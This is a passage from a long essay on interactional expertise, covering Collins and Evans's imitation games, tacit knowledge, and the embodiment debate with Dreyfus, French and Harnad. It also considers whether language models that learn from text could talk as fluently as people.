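*Spot the physicist* (2008), a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), disagrees with the book about who should referee papers. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass for a specialist, because the physicist has done physics and has general skills in mathematics, instruments and handling data. This objection is reasonable, since the mirror designer and the sociologist may both depend on talk to learn what the laser group does, but the designer has also spent years getting equipment to work.

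People can also do part of a job without being able to talk about it expertly. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) describes laboratories that study past climates, where technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples. The technicians don't need to understand the theory behind this work, and a judge who questioned them about it would underrate what they can do.

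### What books leave out

People can also learn about a practice without meeting anyone who does it. Collins and Evans rank several kinds of such knowledge below interactional expertise. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, which consists of isolated facts useful in a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, gives the example of knowing how a bishop moves, which does not make someone a chess player. Popular understanding goes further and comes from good journalism and popular books. Going on to read the research papers gives someone primary source knowledge.

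A person with primary source knowledge may know a great deal, but what they are missing can be hard to see. Collins and Evans's example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed early sightings of gravitational waves. He and a colleague connected these sightings with gamma-ray bursts, flashes of high-energy radiation from space. Other physicists in the field ignored the paper. People who spent time with the physicists knew this, but an outsider who found the paper in a library could not have known, because it looked like any other scientific paper.

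Collins has since written about the episode, so readers can now learn this fact from a book. But new papers keep appearing, and whenever the experts ignored one, someone would have to write a similar warning for readers.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Much of what books leave out is tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Collins distinguished three kinds in a 2010 book, and Reyes-Galindo and Duarte use them to explain what newcomers to a science have to learn.

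Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but hasn't. A student may be stuck on a physics problem because the textbook omits a crucial step, and a classmate who has found it can explain it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and a learner acquires the ability by riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. An example is physicists' sense of which problems are worth working on. Collins thinks he would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational wave physics, though perhaps not a relevant solution.

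An interactional expert on cycling shares the cyclists' collective knowledge but lacks their ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins claimed in 2004, in a passage that Collins and Evans quote, that a person who had never ridden could learn "to say everything that can be said about bicycle-riding" by spending enough time talking with cyclists. The person could then pass a Turing test with a cyclist as the target. Collins and Evans say explicitly that people can get an understanding of a practice from conversation but not the practice itself, so talking with cyclists would not teach the person to ride.

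The claim is plausible for balance, since the cyclist can't type out how she balances any more than the other player can. It is more doubtful when the judge asks about something that cyclists have never discussed. The cyclist can think back to her own rides, while the other player has to work out an answer from what cyclists have said about other things.

### One speaker and the whole group

Collins and Evans distinguish individuals from groups to explain how someone could learn the language of tennis without playing. Their separation principle holds that an individual can learn the language of a practice without taking part in it, but a whole group cannot. If nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk for anyone to learn. Players' experiences on court shape what they say to one another, but someone who has never held a racket can then learn this way of talking from them. Collins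 compares this with English. The way the language developed does not explain how he, as an individual, learned it.

Collins and Evans developed the principle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, in which what people say and what they do belong together. They kept this idea for groups but not for individuals.

Collins and Evans also suggest that interactional expertise is parasitic on the people who carry out the practice. Someone who learned to talk about gravitational waves from physicists and then lost touch with them would gradually stop sounding like a physicist, because the physicists' talk would change with their work. Collins and Evans say this idea still needs testing.

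### The strong interactional hypothesis

In their strong interactional hypothesis, Collins and Evans make their boldest claim about how far someone can get through talk alone. They propose that in "any test involving linguistic discourse alone", nobody could tell a person with maximal interactional expertise from a person with contributory expertise. "Maximal" means as fluent as anyone could become through talk, so the hypothesis is about what is possible in principle, not what a typical sociologist or journalist achieves.

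Collins illustrates the hypothesis with an imaginary person who has been blind and has used a wheelchair since birth. This person has never watched a tennis match but has spent a lot of time talking about tennis with players. According to the hypothesis, they could understand tennis as well as someone who had played all their life, if understanding is judged by conversation rather than by play.

Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a risky claim that others should try to refute. They admit it may be wrong. Their initial evidence was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's description of Madeleine, a severely disabled woman who spoke fluently, but they concede that this source is not reliable for their purpose.

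One failed test would not refute the hypothesis, because the person who failed might not have spent enough time with practitioners. Refuting it would require people who had every opportunity to learn the language and still failed on questions that practitioners could answer. Supporting evidence is also hard to get, since experimenters would have to show that the people who passed had learned from talk alone. Most people who spend years among tennis players have watched some tennis, and many have probably hit a ball. Collins and Evans acknowledge that people who have learned only from talk are rare.

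This makes it easy to explain away any failure as a lack of immersion. To prevent that, experimenters would have to decide beforehand how much immersion is enough. They could also look for a pattern in the failures. If people with long immersion did well on questions about tactics, equipment and players' reputations but always failed on questions about how a bad shot feels, that would count against the hypothesis, even if nobody could say exactly how much immersion was enough.

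Collins has already suggested limiting claims about interactional expertise to people who have not taken part in a practice since early in life, as opposed to since birth. Some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops, and a person with such a condition might fail to understand part of tennis because of the condition rather than because he or she had never played.

### An argument about detector noise

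Collins's most detailed example of his own expertise is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves. He cut the transcript from his book *Gravity's Shadow* (2004) because it was too long, but Collins and Evans print part of it.

A LIGO detector splits a laser beam and sends half down each of two long arms at right angles to each other. Mirrors reflect the light back, and physicists combine the two beams to measure tiny changes in the lengths of the arms. A passing gravitational wave stretches or squeezes each arm by a minute fraction of its length. Anything else that disturbs the measurement is noise. LIGO had a prototype with 40-metre arms, while the full-size detectors were to have four-kilometre arms. Because the change is proportional to the arm's length, it would be a hundred times as large in the full-size detectors and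 therefore easier to detect.

Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought that the team needed more fundamental research on noise before it could build the $100 million machines with confidence. Collins put Spero's case to Barish, who had a strong answer. The prototype had already reduced noise to about the level that LIGO required. If the big detectors did equally well, their extra length would make them a hundred times more sensitive to gravitational waves. Any large unknown source of noise should already have appeared in the prototype, and Barish called the remaining work "engineering".

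Collins interrupts the transcript here and challenges his readers to work out what he said next. He tells them that if they can't, they have less interactional expertise than he does, even if his clear explanations have made them feel they know as much.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique in which an extra mirror sends escaping laser light back into the detector. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why the big detectors needed it if the only important difference was their length. Barish explained that they needed more light to reduce shot noise, which arises because light consists of separate photons that arrive at random. The noise matters less when there are more photons.

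Collins asked whether some noise might depend on how the physicists set up the detector, and Barish replied, "Of course." Power recycling might then produce noise that the prototype's results did not include. Barish agreed that this was possible but said that he was talking about fundamental noise, whereas this was "technical noise", which was boring and hard work to deal with. Collins answered that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had reported unexpected noise whenever the team changed the configuration. Barish said that this was technical noise too.

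Collins clearly did more than recite facts. Barish's argument assumed that the two detectors differed only in length. Without doing a calculation, Collins found another difference and used it to raise a question that Barish had to answer. A reader who had only memorised a definition of power recycling might not have seen that it mattered here.

But Barish did not concede that the design was in danger, and Collins had not shown that it was. In *Gravity's Shadow*, Collins wrote that his own opinion had no consequences, whereas Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it. The exchange was also not an imitation game, because Barish knew whom he was talking to. Collins based his case on Spero's arguments, so it is hard to say how much of the reply was his own. He also did not give the challenge to a group of well-read outsiders, some of whom might have thought of the same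 question.

Collins later passed as a gravitational wave physicist in a proper test, but that was also a test of talk. When he tried to work out some principles of gravitational wave data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans describe this attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

### How high to set the standard

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) object in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that Collins and Evans set the standard too high by treating success in an imitation game as the mark of interactional expertise. Their main example is a group of AIDS activists whom the sociologist Steven Epstein studied. The activists learned the language of medical research and persuaded researchers to change how they tested drugs. Researchers had assumed that they had to show a drug was safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists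 replied that for patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, an experimental drug with serious side effects might do less harm than no drug.

Plaisance and Kennedy think that these activists would probably have failed an imitation game. The activists criticised the medical establishment, and many had no academic training and may have spoken differently from researchers. Collins had an easier task, since he had a PhD and worked at a university, like the physicists he imitated. Plaisance and Kennedy want to return to Collins and Evans's 2002 definition, "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis", with the emphasis on interacting interestingly. They also quote Evan Selinger and John Mix's suggestion that the proof of interactional expertise may be a conversation that makes both sides reconsider an assumption.

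Collins and Evans reply that they never required people to pass. Most of their games compare groups and reveal little about any individual. They propose a thought experiment in which people who claim interactional expertise ask themselves whether they could pass if judges considered only the technical substance of their answers. If not, they should ask which questions they would fail and whether those failures matter to their claim.

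This deals with differences in background and manner of speaking, but not with disagreement. An activist who understands the researchers perfectly may still give different answers because she thinks they are wrong. An imitation game measures how closely she resembles the researchers, so failing it is weak evidence that she doesn't understand them. Turing similarly conceded that a machine could think but play the game badly.

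Collins and Evans worry instead that a looser definition would let people without expertise in vaccine safety claim it, such as the parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, but they had not spent time among the researchers and could not tell which papers to take seriously. Collins and Evans call the diluted concept "interactional expertise lite". To guard against it, they would ask how long people have spent in conversation with the relevant researchers, whether they know without an explanation which publications are credible, and whether the proposed definition ever excludes anyone.

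Plaisance and Kennedy require fluency and an understanding of the expert community, so their definition need not include these parents. But Collins and Evans are right that Plaisance and Kennedy do not explain how to check for either. Collins and Evans's own checks work best when it is clear whom to ask. An American Scientist review of their book pointed out that their conception of expertise fits less well when several specialties compete over a problem.

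The complaint about dilution also applies to Collins and Evans themselves. Selinger and Mix (2004) had already argued in *On interactional expertise* that Collins weakened the concept by putting activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. In the paper that warns against the "lite" version, Collins and Evans extend the term further, to the everyday understanding men and women have of each other's lives. They admit that the term risks covering all language, and try to prevent this by reserving it for cases in which people come to understand practices they do not share.

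### Learning from books and learning by doing

In 2014, Mads Goddiksen questioned whether people need contact with practitioners to learn a practice language. Science students learn much of their field's language from lectures, exercises and teaching assistants, with little contact with leading researchers. Goddiksen saw no reason in principle why someone could not acquire basic interactional expertise from primary sources alone.

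Reyes-Galindo and Duarte grant part of this. Students can learn the tricks of solving textbook problems from classmates or by persistence, and they can understand some expert talk before they are fluent. But Reyes-Galindo and Duarte argue that people can acquire collective tacit knowledge only through immersion. Physicists often dismiss technically competent outsiders who lack it as cranks. Collins and Evans add that students in class learn the language of science as teachers teach it, not the language of research.

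Part of this reply rests on a definition, since nobody can get "interactional expertise" from books if the term includes immersion among practitioners. The factual question is whether someone who had only read about a field could talk about it without practitioners noticing anything wrong. This question also matters for language models, since they learn from text. The Weber paper gives a reason to expect someone who had only read about a field to fail on some questions, but a single case can't show that no amount of reading would be enough.

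Rodrigo Ribeiro's research suggests that talk may not be enough either. He seems to have found that people with deeper practical experience of a job understand it better. Collins and Evans think this is only weak evidence against their hypothesis, because people who do more of the work also tend to hear more of the talk, and either could explain their better understanding. This is a fair criticism, but for the same reason it is hard to credit talk alone when someone who has spent years around a practice speaks fluently about it. A better study would compare people who had spent equal time talking with practitioners but had done different amounts of the work. If those with more practical experience still understood more, Collins and Evans could reply that practice only speeds up learning. To test that, researchers would have to follow the less experienced people long enough to see whether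 they caught up.

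## Whether fluent talk requires a body

Everyone in such a study would have a body, whatever work they had or hadn't done, so the study would leave open whether something without a body could learn to talk as people do. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that a computer could not, and Collins developed some of his ideas about talk and practice in reply to him.

### Dreyfus's argument

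Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), suggested that what distinguishes people from machines is not an immaterial soul but an "involved, self-moving, material body". He revised the argument several times. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), it has roughly four steps:

1. To follow ordinary talk, a listener needs a large background of common sense that speakers leave unsaid.
2. This background consists mostly of skills for dealing with things and people, which human beings have partly because they have bodies.
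3. Nobody can turn these skills into a list of facts and rules.
4. A computer has only facts and rules to work with, so it lacks what ordinary talk presupposes.

For the first two steps, Dreyfus used an example from his opponent, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to mean the window. Dreyfus thought readers do this by imagining what they would feel or do in Mary's place, rather than by consulting facts about dogs and windows. He also challenged Schank's story program, the one that Searle attacked, with questions about a visit to a restaurant, such as whether the waitress walked forwards or backwards and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. Dreyfus concluded that if a program couldn't answer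 these, its correct answers to other questions had been tricks or luck.

For the third step, Dreyfus relied on his brother Stuart's account of skill. Beginners follow rules. A new chess player, for example, learns a numerical value for each piece and the rule to exchange pieces whenever that gains value. A grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. The brothers asked Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, to play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers given to him at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. He was therefore probably not working through rules consciously, though he was only one player and might have been following them unconsciously. Dreyfus compared that suggestion to claiming that people who learned to cycle with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

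In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus granted that chess is a poor example of a skill that needs a body, since a disembodied being could master it by playing on an imagined board. Such a being would need some way to perceive or imagine positions and act on them, but not a human-shaped body.

### Recognising a chair

Dreyfus's best-known example, the chair, is closer to ordinary life. A physicist can describe a chair as a collection of atoms, but that won't help anyone pick out chairs. A list of parts doesn't help much either, because legs and backs come in all shapes, and people recognise them as such only once they have seen that the thing is a chair. Dreyfus argued that even adding "something one can sit on" to the description doesn't separate ordinary chairs from saddles, thrones and toilets.

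Dreyfus thought that something is a chair because of its place in a whole way of living. People get tired, their bodies bend in a certain way, they have tables, floors and lamps, and they eat, write and give lectures. If human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would not be equipment for sitting. In the 1996 article, Dreyfus separated three things that the body contributes: its tendency to tire and fold, the learned skill of sitting, and, for some people, an upbringing in a culture that sits on chairs. People in traditional Japan had the first two but would not have felt drawn to sit on a chair.

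This account convincingly explains why people have chairs and a word for them, but it doesn't yet show that everyone who uses the word correctly must be able to sit.

### Machines that learn from examples

The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument today. Dreyfus was attacking programs whose builders had given them facts and rules, such as Lenat's Cyc, a project to write down the millions of things that everyone takes for granted. By 1992 he thought neural networks were a more plausible approach. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, without anyone writing out the rules. He doubted that they would generalise well enough to be intelligent, but he no longer claimed that every computer program works from rules. Language models are neural networks, so the fourth step does not apply to them.

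Extending the argument to language models requires the further claim that nothing can learn common sense without a body, even from examples. Dreyfus supported something like this claim by pointing out that machines kept failing. In 1972 he wrote that no one knew how to begin building a versatile machine that would type out what people said to it. Phones now do this, using networks trained on recordings, without any face-to-face conversation. Current language models also easily answer questions about waitresses and ears. This doesn't prove that they understand restaurants, but Dreyfus treated failure on simple questions as the sign that something essential was missing, and his defenders can no longer cite such failures.

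### Madeleine and the talking lion

Lenat objected to Dreyfus by citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of Oliver Sacks. She was about 60, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She used a wheelchair and could not use her hands, even to read braille, yet she spoke freely and intelligently. Lenat argued that if Madeleine had acquired common sense without seeing the world or handling things, a computer could too.

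Collins agreed with Lenat about the body, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society. He explained his view with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought this was because a lion's body and activities are so different from ours. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a lion would not have our concept of a chair.

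Collins and Evans reprint Collins's answer from a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book. We would not understand a talking lion, he wrote, because most of "its friends and acquaintances had lion-like bodies and lion-like interests". If people found a lion cub capable of conversation and raised it among humans, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do "in spite of its funny legs". This applies the separation principle to bodies, since a single lion could learn about chairs from the people who use them even though a group of lions would never have come up with chairs.

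Collins distinguished three claims. The social embodiment thesis is that the bodies of a group's members shape the language the group develops. The individual embodiment thesis is that a person can master this language only with the kind of body that shaped it. The minimal embodiment thesis is that a person needs only enough of a body to learn a language and join in the group's talk. Collins accepted the social and minimal theses and rejected the individual one, which he attributed to Dreyfus.

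The individual thesis has awkward consequences. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) reports that Dreyfus had to claim that no sports coach could be any good without having played the sport at the highest level. He also had to find it strange that Collins had passed as a gravitational wave physicist. If this is a fair report, Dreyfus's position was much stronger than he needed. He could have said that a coach must have a body and know what effort and balance are like, without saying that the coach must have played at the highest level.

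### The body Madeleine had

Dreyfus's reply to Lenat was closer to this weaker claim. He pointed out that Madeleine, unlike a computer, had physical and emotional feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that could move around in the world. She was also expert at dealing with people. All this may have helped her imagine what others described, and he thought such imagination might be necessary to get common sense even from books.

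The philosopher Evan Selinger developed the objection in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), a four-part exchange with Dreyfus and Collins. He argued that the body matters when people first acquire language, and challenged Collins to explain how something without a body could learn to speak fluently. As Collins and Evans summarise it, the philosophers' main point was that Madeleine's body gave her a sense of front and back.

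Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but replied that the body in Selinger's argument was only "a vestigial thing". He found it more useful to ask whether and how the ability to join a society declines as the body becomes more limited. Dreyfus thought both had a point, but that Collins was still missing the importance of bodily engagement for "full understanding".

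Collins and Evans were partly arguing about something different from Dreyfus. They test understanding by conversation, so they count a person who talks as practitioners do as having understood. Dreyfus could grant that Madeleine was fluent and still say she lacked something that people who walk and see have. But if no question could reveal this lack, it would make no difference to a judge in an imitation game.

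Madeleine's case counts heavily against the individual embodiment thesis, since she talked well about a world she had never seen and could barely act on. It doesn't show whether someone with no body could do the same, because she had one, and even her hands could feel. *the art of the matter*, a blog post about Sacks's essay, retells how she learned to use her hands at the age of 60. She was fluent before then, which suggests that she hadn't needed to handle things to talk, though she could hear, taste and feel them.

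The case is also incompletely documented. Collins attributes her fluency to long conversations with the people who looked after her, while Dreyfus mentions the books that people read to her. This difference matters for any conclusion about machines that learn from text. Sacks was interested in her hands, so he did not ask judges to compare her answers with those of a woman who could see and walk. Collins and Evans later ran games of this kind with blind people, which provide better evidence than one patient's story.

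Collins eventually changed his mind about part of the argument. He reasoned in 2020 that if Madeleine showed that bodies don't matter for language, then a cat or a dog raised in a human family should become fluent. Many pets live much as human babies do, but none has come close to passing a Turing test. Chimpanzees raised with people have learned very little language. Madeleine had a human brain, which these animals lack, and human brains evolved together with human bodies, including hands, upright walking and organs of speech. Collins therefore says that people need a species body, the kind of body that their species has and that shaped its brain, even if an individual's own body is very unusual.

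Collins distinguishes this from what he calls a generalized body, which has the usual senses, feels gravity and movement, and can tell up from down. Madeleine had a generalized body, while a computer on a desk does not. He accepts that a computer might need one, but complains that nobody has said how many senses a body could lose and still be enough. Some people would also deny that fitting a computer with sensors gives it senses.

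The comparison with pets shows that living among talkers is not enough without a suitable brain. It is weaker evidence on whether a machine needs a body. Evolution produced the human brain in a human body, but an engineer may, as Collins accepts, be able to get a similar result by other means. He thinks a machine that worked like a human brain could learn any human culture through talk alone, unless it turned out to need a generalized body as well.

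### Questions about teddy bears and dry leaves

The psychologist Robert French thought that a judge can detect the effects of a human life in how a player talks. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed asking "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the unconscious associations that people build up by living in the world. The day before the game, the judge puts these questions to a sample of people from the same culture as the human player and averages their answers. During the game, the judge asks both players the same questions and concludes that the player whose answers are closer to the averages is the human.

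One version of the argument uses timing. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". A machine could easily delay its replies, but it would need the right delay for each one.

Another version asks for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how plausible "Flugly" is as the name a child might give a favourite teddy bear. The word is invented, so a dictionary won't help. According to French, people answer by drawing on similar words that it brings to mind. "Snugly" and "cuddly" suggest warmth. "Ugly" would normally count against the name, but in connection with children it also suggests something vulnerable and endearing, as in "The Ugly Duckling". The pleasant associations outweigh the unpleasant ones, and the name seems rather cute. "Flugly" rates poorly as the surname of a glamorous film star, because different associations dominate.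 To answer as people do, a program would need the right associations, with the right strengths for each setting.

French's other main example uses only ordinary words: "Rate dry leaves as hiding places." No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them in autumn, but most people think of this when they see the two ideas paired. French guessed they might give a rating of about 4. He offered similar questions about pens as weapons, jackets as blankets and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He thought it virtually impossible to program all the necessary associations into a machine, which would instead have to acquire them by living as people do, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. He considered such a machine possible in theory but did not expect one in the foreseeable future.

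Questions that depend on unconscious associations would be hard to ban as unfair. French argued that any broad set of questions will include some, and a test without them would be left with questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

French's argument is weak where it moves from "nobody could program this in" to "only experience could supply it", because people write about what they experience. Peter Turney argued in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a disembodied computer could get the associations from a very large collection of text. His program, PMI-IR, searched 350 million web pages and checked whether two words occurred together more often than expected from how common each was. French's rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions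 because it ignored context and how the words in a question were related. The rejoinder added that a clever judge could expose such a program even if it answered many of these questions correctly.

The complaint about context was valid against a program that counted pairs of words, but it does not apply to language models, which use the whole question to produce a reply. A language model can also break an unfamiliar word like "Flugly" into parts it has encountered in other words. Experiments are needed to determine whether its ratings match people's closely enough to pass as human to a judge, and French's method is clear enough to use for this.

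French's scoring rule would need a correction first. His judge chooses the player whose ratings are closer to the human average, but people differ in how they rate things like teddy bears. If a typical person's ratings were about two points from the average and a machine's were typically one point away, the judge would take the machine for the human. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people may well be closer to the average than any one of them. The judge should therefore check whether a player departs from the average about as much as people do, and on the same sorts of question.

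### Eyes on the knees

French also denied that typing hides the players' bodies. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience cycling, crawling, crowded corridors and long trousers differently, so it would form different associations, and enough questions would reveal them. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) again concluded that a typed test can detect physical differences between the players. If so, the test separates physical from intellectual capacities less sharply than Turing hoped.

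French and Collins disagree about such cases. Collins would ask who a being with eyes on its knees had grown up with. A society of such people would surely talk differently about trousers, but one who grew up among us would have learned what most of us say about them. French's example does not separate these two situations. On French's view, a long enough series of questions should also distinguish a blind person from a sighted one, whereas the strong interactional hypothesis predicts that it need not.

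French argued that the test is too narrow, not that machines can't be intelligent. He accepted that anything that passes it is intelligent. He compared it to a test devised by two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They certify something as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats fail, and perhaps only seagulls from that island pass. French thought Turing's game likewise tests for human intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

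If a machine that had never lived a human life passed a rigorous test, French would be wrong that passing requires having lived one, and by his own standard he would have to call the machine intelligent.

### Connecting words with things

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raises a different problem, which remains even if a machine's answers are perfect. A person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word but finds only more Chinese words. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how words get connected to the things they stand for. His solution, like the robot reply to Searle, requires the machine to be able to sense and act.

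A learner needs to connect only some words directly with the world, by learning to pick out the things they name and what to do with them. It can learn the rest from definitions. A dictionary can be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow runs from each word to every word it helps to define. The diagram contains many circles, since "big" may help to define "large" and "large" to define "big". A person who already knows the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle can learn all the others from definitions, one after another. Harnad, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, puts the size of this set at about 1,000 words.

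This fits Madeleine's case well. She could have learned her first thousand words through hearing, taste, touch and movement, and the rest from conversation and books. It also suggests a possible answer to Collins's question about how minimal a body can be: it must be good enough to ground the basic words.

Harnad denies that a language model that learns only from text can work down from words to their grounding. In *Vector Grounding?*, he writes that the model's trouble is that definitions "are circular, which means ungrounded", rather than that they are always incomplete. He says such a model talks so well because it cheats. It has taken in a huge amount of text by people whose words were grounded, which he calls the "Big Gulp", and it uses their sentences as crib notes. He adds that people have no defences against this kind of cheating because, until now, they had never met anything nonhuman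 that came close to talking like a person.

A text-only model cannot pick out a cat in a room or stroke it, so if grounding means having this ability, the model's words are not grounded. The model still might not give itself away in a typed conversation, for reasons that Harnad's account of the crib notes explains. The ability may not be necessary for understanding either. Someone who thinks that the relations among words carry much of their meaning will say that the model understands something about cats, though less than a cat owner does. Many current models also learn from images and can recognise a cat in a photograph, so they are no longer quite the "wordbots" that Harnad describes, even if they have never touched a cat.

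### The total Turing test

Harnad wants a harder test for this reason. He calls the typed test T2. In the total Turing test, or T3, a robot must match a person both in conversation and in what it can do with the things it talks about, and be able to do so for a lifetime. T3 brings back the practical demonstrations that Turing ruled out. Harnad also describes a T4, in which the machine must resemble a person on the inside as well. He thinks a language model "would have a shot at" grounding its basic words if it were also an independent robot that could recognise and handle the things those words refer to, and if it could reach something near human ability.

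Experiments with robots have so far tested only a small part of this. In one, 34 participants interacted with a robot that found information for them and handed over a package, and they tried to tell whether an AI system or a person was operating it. They did no better than chance, but with so few participants, the experiment might have missed a modest ability to tell the difference.

The experiment was also much easier for the machine than T3 would be. The human player had to work through the same robot and so lost most of the skill of a human body. A person handing over a package with a robot's arm may be as clumsy as a program doing the same. In T3, the robot would have to match people using their own hands at any task an observer might choose, from tying a shoelace to comforting a baby. Results from two short tasks are also weak evidence of how a robot would perform over a lifetime.

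Even a robot that passed T3 would not show that fluent talk requires a body, since a machine without one might talk just as well. A more direct experiment would train one copy of a language model in a robot for a long time and train a second copy on descriptions of the same events. Judges could then ask both copies, and some people, about the weight of a wet coat or the best way to carry a full bucket upstairs. If the copy trained in the robot was consistently harder to tell from a person, Dreyfus and French would have better evidence than the failures of early programs gave them.

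## Imitation games between people

Dreyfus, Collins and French argued mostly from imagined players and from Madeleine, whom no judge had tested. In 2004 Collins and Evans began running imitation games to find out how well real people can pass for members of a group they don't belong to. Collins had already used the game in the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women are better than men at spotting a man who is pretending to be a woman. Collins and Evans now suspect that any difference was small and that the early design was too crude to detect it.

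In the design Collins and Evans developed, the judge and the target belong to the same group and the imitator does not. The players sit at computers, and the judge usually asks six to eight questions. The judge then names the imitator, says how certain they are, and explains what gave the imitator away. Collins and Evans use these verdicts to measure how much of the group's language the imitator has learned. If the imitator has full interactional expertise, which means mastering the language of a practice without taking part in it, the judge should only be able to guess.

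A judge may also end up guessing because the questions were useless. To check for this, experimenters need a control condition in which the imitator has had little chance to learn how the target group talks, so a competent judge should identify them. The control usually reverses the roles. In one game, a blind person, who has spent a lifetime among sighted people, poses as sighted before a sighted judge. In the control, a sighted person poses as blind before a blind judge. Collins and Evans call the first game the chance condition, because they expect judges to do no better than chance, and they call the control the identify condition.

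### The identification ratio

Collins and Evans score a set of games with the identification ratio. As Arminen and Simonen (2015), in *Imitaatiopeli vuorovaikutuksellisen asiantuntemuksen ja yhteiskunnallisten jakojen tutkimusvälineenä*, explain, it is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of all verdicts. If judges may decline to choose, the total includes the undecided verdicts:

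identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge correctly identified the imitator, while guessing would produce a ratio of 0. A negative ratio means that judges mistook the imitator for the target more often than they identified him correctly.

Suppose 50 judges question sighted people who are posing as blind. If 28 are right, 12 are wrong and 10 can't decide, the ratio is (28 − 12)/50, or 0.32. Leaving out the undecided judges would raise it to 16/40, or 0.40. If 20 judges are right, 18 wrong and 12 undecided in the reversed game, where blind people pose as sighted, the ratio is 0.04. Arminen and Simonen subtract the second ratio from the first and treat the difference, here 0.28, as a measure of how closed the group is. A difference of 0 means that outsiders and members are equally good at passing as each other.

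When nobody is undecided, the ratio can be converted into a percentage of correct answers. Turing's forecast that judges would be right 70% of the time corresponds to a ratio of 0.40. The New Zealand judges who tried to tell a man from a woman scored −0.14. The ratio does not distinguish between fifty confident judges, half of whom are wrong, and fifty judges who all give up, since both groups score 0.

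### Colour blindness and perfect pitch

Collins and Evans published their first experiments in 2006 with Martin Hall and Rodrigo Ribeiro, who later became a critic of the method. In one, colour-blind people posed as colour-sighted before colour-sighted judges, and colour-sighted people posed as colour-blind before colour-blind judges. The other involved perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People without it posed as having it, and people with it posed as lacking it.

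Collins and Evans later collected their results in *Quantifying the Tacit* (2014), and Arminen and Simonen reprint the ratios.

| Group | Outsiders posing as members | Members posing as outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Blind people | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Gay people | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Active Christians | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Women | 0.16 | 0.10 |

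In the colour experiment, judges couldn't tell from talk about colour which person was colour-blind when the colour-blind person was the imitator, but they often noticed when the sighted person was pretending. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) summed up the experiment by saying that people can't tell the two apart, which is true only of the first case.

The theory of interactional expertise predicts this asymmetry. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours since childhood, but most colour-sighted people have rarely heard colour-blind people discuss how they manage. Many believe, for example, that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by the position of the lit lamp. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) quotes Ribeiro and his co-author Lima, who say that colour-blind people know this is a mistake and that others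 make it. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights and wait for the wrong answer. People with perfect pitch are also a minority who live among people without it, so they too should pass more easily than the people who imitate them.

The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. In both, the successful imitators belonged to the minority. Someone might explain the pitch result by saying that it is easier to hide an ability than to fake one, but the successful imitators in the colour experiment were faking an ability.

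The colour result is statistically weak. If there were no real asymmetry, a gap that large would still turn up about 4% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the analysis treated all the verdicts as independent even though some people played several roles. The gap for perfect pitch is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

### People blind from early life

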